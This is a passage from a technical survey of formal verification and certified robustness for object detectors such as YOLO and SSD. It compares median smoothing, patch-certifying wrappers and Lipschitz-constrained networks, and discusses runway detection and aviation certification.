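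largest ε with a proof ≤ ε* ≤ smallest ε with a successful attack

A failed attack does not appear in this formula because it gives no bound. For example, one of Liang and colleagues' test sets shows people in shirts with adversarial patterns that other researchers had optimised against older detectors. YOLO11s still found every person wearing one, but a patch trained for YOLO11s itself succeeded on every image included in the count.

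The same reasoning applies to a set of images:

share proved ≤ share robust ≤ 1 − share refuted

For the YOLOv3-tiny with max pooling at brightness 0.3, 15 of 50 images were proved robust and 2 were refuted, so the number of robust images is between 15 and 48. A better verifier can raise the lower limit and a better attack can reduce the upper one, so a wide gap alone isn't enough to tell whether the verifier or the attack is too weak.

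Most published attacks give only an upper limit on robustness. Liang and colleagues' patch for YOLO11s leaves at most 21.7% of the counted images robust to patches of that size and position, on the test sets similar to the patch's training images. The real share could be lower, because they used one patch for all images and a patch made for each image would be stronger. ROSAR's tolerances are also upper estimates, apart from the rounding in its search.

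Cohen and colleagues proved 97% of boxes safe on a runway network when each pixel value could change by up to 0.0004. The runway attack on SSD typically changed pixel values by 0.0006 and left almost no correct detections. These figures cannot serve as lower and upper bounds on the change a detector tolerates, because they come from different networks, image sizes and kinds of limit. To get both bounds for one detector, researchers would have to run the attack on the verified network within the verifier's limits. They should also save each successful attack image as an ordinary file and test it again, because rounding to 256 levels can erase changes this small. An attack that disappears after rounding still refutes the property given to the verifier, but it would not threaten a detector that reads its images from such files.

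## Guarantees for detectors that are wrapped or rebuilt

Researchers can change a detector so that a guarantee follows from its construction, instead of proving something about the existing detector. A wrapper runs the unchanged trained network on many altered copies of the image and combines the results. Because it needs only the network's outputs, it works on full-size anchor-based detectors that no formal verifier has handled, including YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN. The guarantee covers the wrapped detector, not the network alone, and Liu and colleagues use this difference to distinguish median smoothing from their own statistical guarantee. Rebuilding a detector means replacing the network's layers.

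### The median of many noisy copies

Chiang and colleagues introduced median smoothing in 2020 as the first certified defence for object detectors. They make many noisy copies of the image by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, run the full detector, including NMS, on each copy, and take the median of each box coordinate. A small change to the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so the median cannot move far.

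The bound uses Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the ℓ2 norm of the change is less than ε, the median on the altered image lies between two percentiles of the same coordinate on the clean image:

lower percentile = Φ(−ε/σ)

upper percentile = Φ(ε/σ)

When ε equals σ, these are Φ(−1) = 0.16 and Φ(1) = 0.84. To see why the upper limit holds, let t be the 84th percentile of a box's left edge over noisy copies of the clean image. The edge is at or below t with probability Φ(1). An attack of size σ moves the centre of the noise by one standard deviation, which can lower a probability of Φ(1) to no less than Φ(0) = 0.5. At least half of the altered image's noisy copies therefore have the edge at or below t, so their median left edge is also at or below t. The lower limit follows in the same way.

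Suppose the true box is 100 pixels square with its left edge at pixel 100, the 16th and 84th percentiles of the left edge are at pixels 94 and 106, and the other three edges have the same 6-pixel margin. The lowest IoU among the 16 extreme boxes is then 0.88² ≈ 0.77.

A mean would give a much weaker bound than a median. If one copy in a hundred puts the edge 500 pixels away, the mean moves by 5 pixels and the median hardly changes. The bound on a mean also depends on the whole range of values the edge could take, while the bound on a median depends only on how closely the outputs cluster.

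In their experiments, Chiang and colleagues set σ to 0.25 and ε to 0.36, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The theoretical limits are then the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. They estimate these from 2,000 noisy copies and require 99.999% confidence in each limit, which widens the limits to roughly the 5th and 95th percentiles of the sample.

The noise is far larger than the attacks it protects against. A standard deviation of 0.25 is about 64 steps on the 256-level brightness scale, whereas an attack of size 0.36, spread evenly over a 640-pixel colour image, changes each value by about a twelfth of a step. A detector trained on ordinary photographs performs poorly on such noisy images, so Chiang and colleagues put a denoising network in front of it. Without the denoiser, the smoothed YOLOv3's mAP drops from 32.0% to 9.5%.

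### Matching boxes across copies

A median requires values of the same quantity, but a detector outputs boxes in varying number and order. If one copy yields a dog and then a cat, and the next yields only the cat, the first boxes belong to different animals.

Chiang and colleagues therefore sort the boxes by location and separate them into bins, one for each combination of class and cell in a 3 by 3 grid over the image. A dog that is missing from some copies then no longer affects how the cat boxes are matched. When boxes are sorted by score without bins, YOLOv3 reaches a mAP of 17.6% and a certified mAP of 1.2%. Using bins and sorting by location raises these to 32.0% and 4.2%. The matching remains imperfect because a box centred near a grid line can switch bins from one copy to the next.

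Certified mAP is a lower bound on the mAP under any attack of the permitted size. A box counts towards it if its class cannot change and its IoU with the true box cannot fall below 0.5. The table shows the results on 5,000 COCO images.

| Detector | mAP alone | mAP smoothed | Certified mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.7% | 31.9% | 4.2% |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.3% | 30.5% | 1.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.5% | 29.9% | 1.5% |

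The certified values are low partly because of how the method treats missing boxes. When a noisy copy has too few boxes to fill a bin, the method fills the gap with infinity. If a box is missing from its position in more than about 5% of the copies, its upper limit is infinite and it gets no certificate. Small or faint objects will rarely be detected in 95% of the copies, even after denoising.

The true robustness of the smoothed detector may be much higher than the certified value. When Chiang and colleagues attacked it with DAG, recall fell by only 1.1%. But they used 20 steps and estimated each gradient from five noisy copies, so a more thorough attack might reduce recall further. The true robustness could be anywhere in the wide gap between the certified value and the attack result.

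Running the detector 2,000 times per image is too slow for most real-time uses. At the 51 milliseconds per run that Redmon and Farhadi reported for YOLOv3, one image takes 1 minute and 42 seconds, not counting the denoiser.

### Two wrappers against patches

A printed patch that covers 1% of a 640 × 640 image and changes each value there by 0.5 has an ℓ2 norm of about 55, far above a limit of 0.36. Patch certificates instead rely on the patch being confined to one place.

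*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) adds a second network to an ordinary detector to estimate whether each part of the image contains an object. Each of the second network's features depends on only 33 by 33 pixels. On a 416-pixel image, a patch 32 pixels wide can therefore affect only about 8 by 8 of the network's 48 by 48 feature positions, whatever is printed on it. If the map of these estimates has a cluster of high values that the ordinary detector's boxes don't account for, DetectorGuard raises an alert and outputs no boxes.

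To certify an object, Xiang and Mittal take each permitted patch position, set all the values the patch could reach to zero, which is the worst case, and check whether a cluster remains inside the object's true box. If an object is certified, DetectorGuard either outputs a box covering part of it or raises an alert. The certificate doesn't guarantee the class or a minimum overlap, and a car still needs a safe response to an alert, which an attacker might trigger on purpose.

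*ObjectSeeker*, by Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), does not use alerts. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and, for each line, blacks out each side in turn. The detector runs on the resulting 120 masked images and on the original. If a patch lies wholly on one side of a line, one of the two masks removes it, so the detector's output on that masked image is the same whatever the patch looked like. An image can therefore be certified against infinitely many patches by running the detector on a finite number of clean, masked images.

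The masked images produce many partial and duplicate boxes. ObjectSeeker deletes a masked-image box if a box of the same class from the original image covers more than 60% of it. It merges the remaining masked-image boxes into clusters and outputs the smallest box around each cluster. An attacker can influence this step by creating boxes on images where the patch is still visible, so the certificate has to hold for any such boxes. With τ = 0.6, it guarantees that some output box covers more than the following share of the object:

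(τ · area of masked-image box − its area outside the true box) / area of true box

Suppose a dog's box is 100 by 100 pixels, and on a masked image the detector finds only the dog's left half, in a box of 50 by 100 pixels. If ObjectSeeker keeps this smaller box, the output covers half of the dog's box. If ObjectSeeker deletes it because of another box, that other box must cover more than 60% of the smaller box, which is more than 0.6 × 5,000 / 10,000 = 30% of the dog's box. In either case, the guaranteed coverage is more than 30%.

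The certificate sets no upper limit on the size of the output box. A single "dog" box around a whole 640-pixel image would satisfy it, although the box's IoU with this dog is 0.02. Such a box might still be enough for emergency braking, but not for locating a runway from an aircraft. Both wrappers' certificates also cover only attacks that hide objects, not attacks that create false ones.

### How many objects the patch wrappers certify

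The main results count an object as certified even if the guaranteed box covers only a tiny part of it. They report certified recall (the share of all labelled objects that have a certificate) at a confidence threshold where the detector finds 80% of objects on clean VOC images or 60% on COCO. The three numbers in each cell are for a patch far from, close to and over the object.

| Wrapper and detector | Patch, share of image | VOC: far / close / over | COCO: far / close / over |
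|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard, YOLOv4 | 0.6% | 24.6 / 18.6 / 7.5% | 10.1 / 6.5 / 1.9% |
| DetectorGuard, Faster R-CNN | 0.6% | 25.7 / 19.4 / 8.0% | 10.7 / 6.8 / 2.0% |
| DetectorGuard, YOLOR | 1% | 32.7 / 25.1 / 12.0% | 13.7 / 8.0 / 3.0% |
| ObjectSeeker, YOLOR | 1% | 58.9 / 46.7 / 18.0% | 41.5 / 28.8 / 15.5% |
| DetectorGuard, Swin | 1% | 31.2 / 23.0 / 10.4% | 11.4 / 6.8 / 2.4% |
| ObjectSeeker, Swin | 1% | 68.0 / 55.2 / 22.5% | 34.9 / 24.8 / 11.7% |

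YOLOR is a one-stage relative of YOLOv4, and "Swin" here is a Mask R-CNN with a transformer backbone. The first two rows come from Xiang and Mittal and the others from Xiang and colleagues. The two papers define "far", "close" and "over" differently, so only the last four rows are directly comparable. In those rows, ObjectSeeker certifies more objects throughout, although its certificates also guarantee the class. Without the class guarantee, its figures rise by about three points.

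A better detector would do little to improve DetectorGuard's certified recall. When Xiang and Mittal simulated a detector that makes no mistakes on clean VOC images, certified recall for distant patches rose only to 28.6%, because the second network is the bottleneck. ObjectSeeker is limited mainly by patches over the object, which can hide the part the detector needs. As the patch grows from 1% to 10% of the image, certified recall falls for patches over the object but barely changes for other patches.

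Neither wrapper reduces accuracy much on clean images. DetectorGuard lowers YOLOv4's mAP on VOC from 92.9% to 92.4% and raises a false alert on 4.0% of the images. ObjectSeeker lowers YOLOR's mAP from 94.3% to 92.9%. The effect on speed is larger. DetectorGuard roughly doubles the running time, and ObjectSeeker needs 121 runs of the detector. With eight graphics cards and other optimisations, ObjectSeeker can process a VOC image in 40 milliseconds.

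Several patches at once are much harder to handle. For two patches, ObjectSeeker combines its masks in pairs, which gives about 4,600 different masked images instead of 120. On 200 VOC images with two half-size patches, it certified 51.7%, 24.6% and 5.1% of objects for the three locations. Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) argue in *SpaNN* that this version requires a lot of computation and only works if the number of patches is known in advance.

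### Certified and uncertified patch defences

Uncertified defences can outperform certified ones against a particular attack. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine uncertified defences with the two certified wrappers. Under one published patch attack, YOLOv3's average precision for detecting people was 32.2% without a defence, 68.5% with DetectorGuard and 69.2% with ObjectSeeker. It was 87.4% with NutNet, the best uncertified defence.

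This comparison favours the uncertified defences, because the attacker had not designed the patch to get past them. In a separate test, Zheng and colleagues built attacks with knowledge of each defence and got past several of them. The defence PAD held up well, but it takes about 30 seconds per image. A certified object is safe from such tailored attacks as long as the patches stay within the assumed size and number. For objects without a certificate, which are the majority in most of the tests above, a wrapper is only an empirical defence.

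More recent work on patch certificates has mostly returned to classifiers. *CertMask* (2025) reduces the number of masks needed to cover every patch position. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends certificates to images that the classifier gets wrong or labels inconsistently under different masks. Neither method certifies boxes, and "certified detection" in the second paper means detecting an attack.

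### An SSD with a limit on amplification

Lébé and colleagues rebuilt SSD so that small changes to the image cannot grow on their way through most of the network. A function g has Lipschitz constant L if, for every image x and every change δ,

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖δ‖

with both sides measured in the ℓ2 norm. The constants of successive layers multiply, so ten layers that can each double a change may amplify it 1,024-fold. If every layer has a constant of 1, the whole network has a constant of at most 1.

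For a convolution, the constant is its largest singular value, the most by which it can stretch any input. Capping this value would be enough for the limit, but directions with small singular values would then fade from layer to layer, along with the gradients that training needs. LipSSD therefore pushes all the singular values towards 1. It scales the weight matrix M so that none of them exceeds 1, and then repeats the update

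M ← 1.5 M − 0.5 M Mᵀ M

Each singular value s changes to 1.5s − 0.5s³. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999, while a value of 1 does not change.

Lébé and colleagues also replace ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts values within small groups without discarding any. Most pooling layers now output the square root of the sum of squares in each window. One max-pooling layer with overlapping windows remains, and it can amplify a change by a factor of 3.

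The limit covers the class scores but not the boxes. Lébé and colleagues left the box head unconstrained because it is unclear how well Lipschitz networks can predict continuous values such as offsets. The box head consists of ordinary convolutions, so one could calculate its Lipschitz constant after training, but the design does not keep it small. A second version, SLipSSD, rescales the convolutions to gain accuracy but also has a larger constant for the class scores.

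The table shows the mAP on unaltered images, followed by the range under the attacks Lébé and colleagues ran on the ordinary SSD.

| Test images | ε | SSD | SLipSSD | LipSSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 3 | 78.7; 0.0 to 2.6 | 65.1; 7.0 to 40.0 | 56.6; 16.6 to 52.0 |
| KITTI | 1 | 79.8; 20.9 to 34.8 | 80.0; 53.8 to 76.3 | 76.8; 65.3 to 76.4 |
| LARD | 1 | 95.1; 1.6 to 16.0 | 95.4; 15.4 to 34.8 | 94.8; 20.3 to 47.7 |

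On road scenes and runways, the rebuilt detectors are far more robust and almost as accurate. On VOC, LipSSD loses 22 points on unaltered images, though part of that drop may come from training the backbone from scratch. Engineers can adjust the trade-off through a temperature setting in the training loss, where higher values favour accuracy over robustness.

Combining SLipSSD with adversarial training helped mainly against attacks not used in training. At ε = 5 on VOC, the combination scored 53.7 under the label-changing attack, compared with 38.4 for an adversarially trained SSD. It did slightly worse than that SSD under the two attacks used in training. The robustness gains from reconstruction do not depend on anchor boxes, since a similar reconstruction of the anchor-free FCOS also became much more robust.

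All these figures measure robustness against particular attacks. Lébé and colleagues issue no certificates, as their appendix states. A constant L for the class scores would allow a partial certificate. The gap between two scores of one anchor box can shrink by at most √2 · L · ε, so the class cannot change if the gap is larger than that. With L = 3 and ε = 1, the gap would have to exceed about 4.2. The certificate would not cover the box's position or the effect of NMS.

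A verifier can certify the boxes of a rebuilt detector if it can bound the new network's outputs. Lébé and colleagues describe Nirala and Sarkar's runway detector as a modified YOLOv2 trained and certified with IBP on 128-pixel crops.

### Comparing the three approaches

| Method | Detectors | Permitted change | Guarantee | Accuracy on clean images | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing | YOLOv3, Mask R-CNN, Faster R-CNN | any change with ℓ2 norm below 0.36 | right class and IoU of at least 0.5, with high confidence | mAP falls by 17 to 21 points | 2,000 runs per image |
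| DetectorGuard | YOLOv4, Faster R-CNN, YOLOR, Swin | one patch of limited size | a box on part of the object, or an alert | mAP falls by about 1 point or less; some false alerts | about twice the running time |
| ObjectSeeker | YOLOR, Swin | one patch of limited size | a box of the right class on part of the object | mAP falls by about 1 point | 121 runs per image |
| LipSSD | SSD, retrained | tested with ℓ2 norms of 1 to 3 | none | mAP falls by 0 to 22 points | no slowdown in use; training takes twice as long |

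These methods cannot be ranked by their certified percentages, because the percentages refer to different attacks and different kinds of success. Median smoothing gives the only guarantee on the box's position, but it covers only tiny changes and few objects. The patch wrappers certify many more objects against a visible, physical attack, but with a much looser requirement on the box. They certify nothing against a faint change spread over the whole image, since no mask could remove it.

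The certificates also differ in whether they can be used while the detector is running. The patch wrappers check certificates on clean test images with known true boxes, so their output on a live camera image doesn't show whether a particular object is certified. Median smoothing can provide bounds for each box edge without knowing the true box. If the camera's image has already been attacked, the bounds still contain the edge that the smoothed detector would have output for the clean image, because the guarantee works in both directions.

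LipSSD is the only one of the three approaches that adds no delay, so it is the easiest to fit into a real-time system. However, it is also the hardest to rely on against an unknown attack. It might also be used as the detector in median smoothing. If its outputs vary less between noisy copies of an image, the percentiles lie closer together and more boxes can be certified. The noise would be a severe test, since at σ = 0.25 its typical norm on a 300×300 image is about 130, while the attacks LipSSD faced on VOC were of size 3. But LipSSD has to be trained from scratch anyway, so its developers could include noisy images in the training.

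## How verified models differ from deployed detectors

Brückner and colleagues call the SSD and YOLO models they verified "realistic". The table compares these models with YOLO26, the newest detector Ultralytics has released. The YOLO26 column covers its five sizes and mostly follows the documentation by Jocher and colleagues.

| | Competition's YOLOv2 | SSD | YOLOv3-tiny | YOLO26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
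| Input image | 52 × 52 | 128 × 128 | 128 × 128 | 640 × 640 |
| Numbers in the input | 8,112 | 49,152 | 49,152 | 1,228,800 |
| Parameters | reduced backbone | 11.3 million | 8.7 million | 2.4 to 55.7 million |
| Pooling | not described | average instead of max | average instead of max | includes max |
| Classes | 20 | 1 | 1 | 80 |
| Objects per image | 1 | 1 | 1 | up to 300 detections |
| NMS | replaced by top-scoring box | replaced by top-scoring box | replaced by top-scoring box | on by default, optional |
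| Anchor boxes | 845 | yes | 240 | none; 8,400 grid positions |
| Numerical precision | presumably exact arithmetic | presumably exact arithmetic | presumably exact arithmetic | 32-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit |
| Time to verify one image at brightness 0.1 | 24 s | 731 s | 191 s | no sound proof |

### Detectors in use in late 2026

Ultralytics' software is a useful guide to how detectors are used in practice, although it doesn't cover those that manufacturers build for themselves. *Ultralytics Launches Its Own Vision-Language Models* (IT Business Net, 2026), a company press release, reports more than 358 million downloads of Ultralytics' Python package and 4.6 billion daily uses of its YOLO models. These figures are the company's own and don't show which models people run.

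In its *YOLO12* documentation, Ultralytics recommends YOLO11 or YOLO26 for most production work. Its software also supports RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector. None of these three models uses anchor boxes. The vision-language models in the press release find objects from a text description, but Ultralytics promotes them mainly for labelling images, which customers then use to train a small, real-time YOLO model.

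The move away from NMS has been less steady. Ultralytics' *YOLO26 vs YOLOv10* credits YOLOv10, which Tsinghua University researchers released in May 2024, with bringing NMS-free detection to the YOLO family. Ultralytics launched YOLO26 as an NMS-free detector on 14 January 2026, and an earlier version of Ultralytics' guide described NMS-free detection as the default. The current version gives NMS as the default again because it raises mAP by 0.6 to 0.8 points.

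YOLO26 can run with or without NMS because it trains two heads on the same backbone. One head produces several candidate boxes per object, and NMS then removes the duplicates. The other learns to produce a single box per object, so its output only needs filtering by a confidence threshold.

### What becomes easier to verify, and what becomes harder

With the NMS-free head, every box that passes the score threshold appears in the output, as long as no more than 300 pass. A verifier can therefore check the 8,400 boxes one at a time, whereas NMS could require comparing up to 35 million pairs.

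However, no later step removes a duplicate if the network produces one. Suppose two neighbouring grid positions can detect the same dog, and the confidence threshold is 0.25. As the image gets brighter, the first position's score falls from 0.8 to 0.2 while the second's rises from 0.1 to 0.7. The detector might output exactly one box at every brightness, but the two score ranges, taken separately, also allow two boxes or none. To rule out those cases, the verifier would have to track how the scores change together or split the brightness range into smaller intervals.

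YOLO26 also simplifies the box calculation by dropping the softmax averaging used in the heads of YOLOv8 and YOLO11. It predicts four distances, from the grid position to each edge of the box, so decoding needs only addition and multiplication by known numbers. Because each edge depends only on its own distance, the 16-box rule of Cohen and colleagues gives the tightest IoU bounds that four separate ranges allow. The coupling of centre and size that Brückner and colleagues introduced for anchor boxes is therefore unnecessary.

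Brückner and colleagues consider anchor-free heads very hard to verify. This is plausible for YOLOv8 and YOLO11, but less so for YOLO26, because its box decoding is simpler than YOLOv3's.

The layers before the head are the greater problem because some of them use attention. Attention might spread only slowly in deployed YOLO models. Ultralytics advises against using YOLO12, which is built around attention, in most production systems because it can be unstable to train, uses a lot of memory and runs slowly on CPUs. RT-DETR relies on attention much more heavily than YOLO26 does.

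Attention has so far been verified only at a very small scale. The benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues has two image classifiers, with two and three layers, for 32-by-32-pixel images. They are only about 60% accurate on ten everyday classes. The classifiers divide each image into 4 or 16 patches, whereas an attention layer on YOLO26's coarsest grid compares 400 positions. The team that built the classifiers also replaced one type of normalisation layer with a simpler one.

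### Anchor-based models on embedded hardware

Older detectors remain relevant partly because chip makers and software vendors still document them. The *YOLO/PASCAL-VOC detection tutorial* from BrainChip, a maker of low-power AI chips, teaches object detection with an anchor-based YOLO model. OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running neural networks, includes a YOLOv2 with 50.6 million parameters, and an OpenVINO page describes a tiny version. Both take 416 by 416 pixel images and have the same output layout as the competition's network.

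These examples show that such models are still supported, but not how many devices run them. They concern only YOLO, so they are not evidence about the use of SSD.

NMS is likely to outlast anchor boxes on embedded devices. According to Ultralytics, several export formats for such hardware, including those for Google's Edge TPU and Qualcomm's chips, fall back to the head that needs NMS when they cannot run the NMS-free head. Replacing YOLOv3 with YOLO26 on one of these devices would remove the anchor boxes but keep NMS. Research on verifying NMS therefore applies to many new detectors as well as old ones.

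Engineers can also choose an older detector because it is easier to verify. On everyday photographs, this would greatly reduce accuracy. OpenVINO reports an mAP of 63.9% for its full YOLOv2 and 35.4% for the tiny version. The loss may be much smaller on a narrow task, since the YOLOv3-tiny that Brückner and colleagues trained on 128-pixel runway images reached 98.8%.

### A runway detector from camera to output

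The proofs about runway detectors cover the computation from a resized image to a bounding box. On an aircraft, the result also depends on the camera, the resizing, the chip that runs the network and the software that tracks the runway across frames.

None of the published tests involves a camera. Brückner and colleagues used LARD images from Google Earth and measured accuracy on synthetic test images. Good results on these images don't show how well the detector would perform in glare or through a wet windscreen.

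Shrinking the image limits how early the detector can find the runway. In a 640-pixel image from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a runway 45 metres wide spans ten pixels at a distance of about 2.5 kilometres. If the image is shrunk to 128 pixels, the runway reaches that width only at 500 metres. At 70 metres per second, the aircraft is then 7 seconds from the runway instead of 36.

Cropping the image first, as Brückner and colleagues did for their 64-pixel model, would avoid the loss. In flight, however, navigation data or another detector would have to supply the crop position, and an error in that position could cut the runway out of the image before it reaches the verified network.

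The arithmetic of resizing is a smaller problem. If each new pixel is an average of old ones, changing the old pixels by at most ε changes the new ones by at most ε, so a proof for the resized image covers the same ε at the original resolution. This guarantee fails for bicubic resizing, which gives some neighbouring pixels negative weights. Halfway between pixels, a common version uses weights of −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16 along each axis. Their absolute values sum to 1.25, so a change of ε can grow to 1.56ε across both axes. Since both kinds of resizing are linear, a verifier could include either as an extra first layer.

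Camera movement is much harder to cover. One competition benchmark models it for image classifiers in indoor scenes. Ladner and colleagues give a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees as examples of the movements it permits. In the 640-pixel runway image, that rotation would move the picture by about 0.003 pixels. An aircraft in turbulence could easily turn by a degree, which would move the picture by about 11 pixels.

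### Rounding on the chip

Verification algorithms usually treat a network as a formula over exact real numbers, but computers round the results of their arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues revised the 2026 competition's rules because the same network can give slightly different results in two programs. If a counterexample violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 on the outputs, the organisers don't penalise the verifier that found it, but they don't use it to refute another verifier's proof.

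Quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits to save time and memory, causes much larger errors. If the outputs of a layer run from 0 to 6 and the chip stores them as 8-bit integers, neighbouring values are 0.024 apart and rounding can change each output by up to 0.012. These errors occur in every quantised layer, even when the camera image is unchanged.

A verifier could cover them by adding an uncertainty of 0.012 to every output of such a layer, but this would loosen all later bounds. It could instead analyse the quantised network directly. The competition includes traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are almost all +1 or −1, but these output only a label, with no boxes.

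Quantisation can also change which head runs. For 8-bit models on one version of NVIDIA's software for embedded computers, Ultralytics uses the head that needs NMS, even if the user asked for the NMS-free one. A proof about the original model would then not cover the head that runs on the device. Ultralytics' *New Release* also warns that some runtimes and quantised configurations support neither NMS-free models nor models with NMS built in.

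### From single images to an approach

One minute of video from a landing aircraft, at 30 frames per second, contains 1,800 images. Proving that the 128-pixel YOLOv3-tiny is robust to brightness changes of 0.1 takes 191 seconds per image, so proving it for the whole video would take about four days. The proofs would still cover only that recorded landing approach.

Tracking software can keep following the runway when the detector misses it for a frame or two. Suppose the detector runs at 30 frames per second and fails on 2% of frames, independently of one another, and the tracker loses the runway after three misses in a row. The chance that three given frames all fail is 0.02³, or 8 in a million, so the tracker would lose the runway about once every 70 minutes, while the detector alone would miss it about every 1.7 seconds. But dirt on the lens or low sun affects many frames in a row, and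 then the tracker helps much less. A guarantee for single images therefore isn't enough to work out how often the whole system fails.

In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues studied two Boeing systems that illustrate the difference between images and later stages. The first is called an object detection system, but its network is a classifier that labels a 255-by-255-pixel image as a vehicle, a person or something unfamiliar. When every pixel value could change by up to 0.0001, they proved the network robust on all 20 test images, taking about 40 minutes for each. When the limit was 0.001, they proved it robust on 6 images and not robust on 2, and the other 12 timed out after two hours.

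The second system warns of collisions during landing. Its network takes eight numbers, including the positions and speeds of the aircraft and another vehicle, and the verifier settled every case in under a second. Proofs about the decision are thus much easier than proofs about the image, but they assume the positions are correct. Kouvaros and colleagues call scale the biggest challenge for industrial use, especially when verifying a complete system with its feedback loops.

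### What aviation regulators expect

In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to verify that a trained model is stable across its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work. A model is stable if small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. Developers should also test robustness under adverse conditions. Formal methods can provide evidence, but the guidance doesn't require them.

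In a 2023 joint report, EASA and the aviation supplier Collins Aerospace examined this option using the example of a network that estimates the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. Collins also contributed three such networks to the verification competition, separately from the six large-image cases that verifiers refuted. In the report by Ladner and colleagues, the company says that approval of safety-critical functions requires high-assurance verification methods, and that robustness checks help show the absence of unintended behaviour.

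The component benchmark has three types of property. In robustness properties, 2 to 16 of the inputs vary by 5% to 40%. Monotonicity properties concern how the estimate changes when inputs shift in one direction. "If-then" properties require the estimate to stay in an expected range when the inputs lie in given ranges.

A runway detector could similarly be required to predict a larger box as the aircraft approaches, and to find the runway from every position on a normal approach within two kilometres. The second requirement is difficult to verify because nobody can describe all the possible images from those positions by setting limits on pixel values. Proofs around 50 test images cover only a tiny part of them.

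Two other competition benchmarks suggest a way around this. They connect an image generator to the network under test, so that a few numbers control the whole image. In one, the generator takes a distance and four numbers for the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance. The verifier then checks the distance estimated by the network under test. The other benchmark applies the same idea to an aircraft steering along a taxiway.

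A generator of runway images could take the aircraft's position and the lighting as inputs, which would let a verifier cover a continuous range of approaches. The proof would hold only for generated images, so its value would depend on how closely they resemble images from the aircraft's camera. The competition's vehicle images are only 32 or 64 pixels wide.

### How far the word "realistic" is justified

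Brückner and colleagues contrast their models with the small networks in earlier studies, which output the four edges of a single box. The word "realistic" is fair by that standard, but it fits some rows of the table much better than others when the comparison is with deployed detectors.

The SSD and YOLOv3-tiny have parameter counts between those of the smallest and medium YOLO26 models, which have 2.4 and 20.4 million parameters. YOLOv3-tiny is almost the standard network, since reducing 80 classes to one removes only about 180,000 weights from its last layers, or 2% of the total. The competition's YOLOv2 differs more from the original because its backbone is much smaller.

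The anchor boxes are realistic too, because the verified models keep their usual decoding formulas and YOLOv3-tiny keeps both of its heads. However, these models represent older detectors than the ones Ultralytics now recommends. Replacing max pooling with average pooling is a modest compromise, since it barely affected accuracy on runways and engineers could deploy the altered network.

The rows for classes and objects describe a much easier task than general detection. A detector with one class cannot confuse a runway with another type of object, which leaves two of the three conditions for a correct result, the right number of boxes and sufficient overlap. The top-box rule then prevents the detector from outputting too many boxes. The rule may suit an approach to an airport with a single runway, but not a street with several cars and pedestrians. YOLOv2 has 20 classes, but its test images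 also contain only one object each.

Numerical precision is an open question for all the verified models, because a proof with exact arithmetic doesn't automatically cover an 8-bit version. Verification takes twelve minutes per image, which is acceptable for a one-off check before deployment. That is far too slow during a flight, but the proof doesn't need to run then.

Input size is the largest difference. A 640×640 image has 25 times as many values as a 128×128 one, and YOLOv3-tiny would have about 14 million neurons whose activation function bends at zero, instead of 560,000. If verification time grew only in proportion to the number of pixels, an image that now takes 191 seconds at brightness 0.1 would take about 80 minutes.

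The measured times suggest faster growth. The 64-pixel YOLOv3-tiny took 20 seconds per image at the same setting, so doubling the side length multiplied the time by about nine. If that trend continued, a 640-pixel image would take about nine and a half hours. This is a rough extrapolation from two separately trained networks, and it assumes the verifier doesn't run out of memory.
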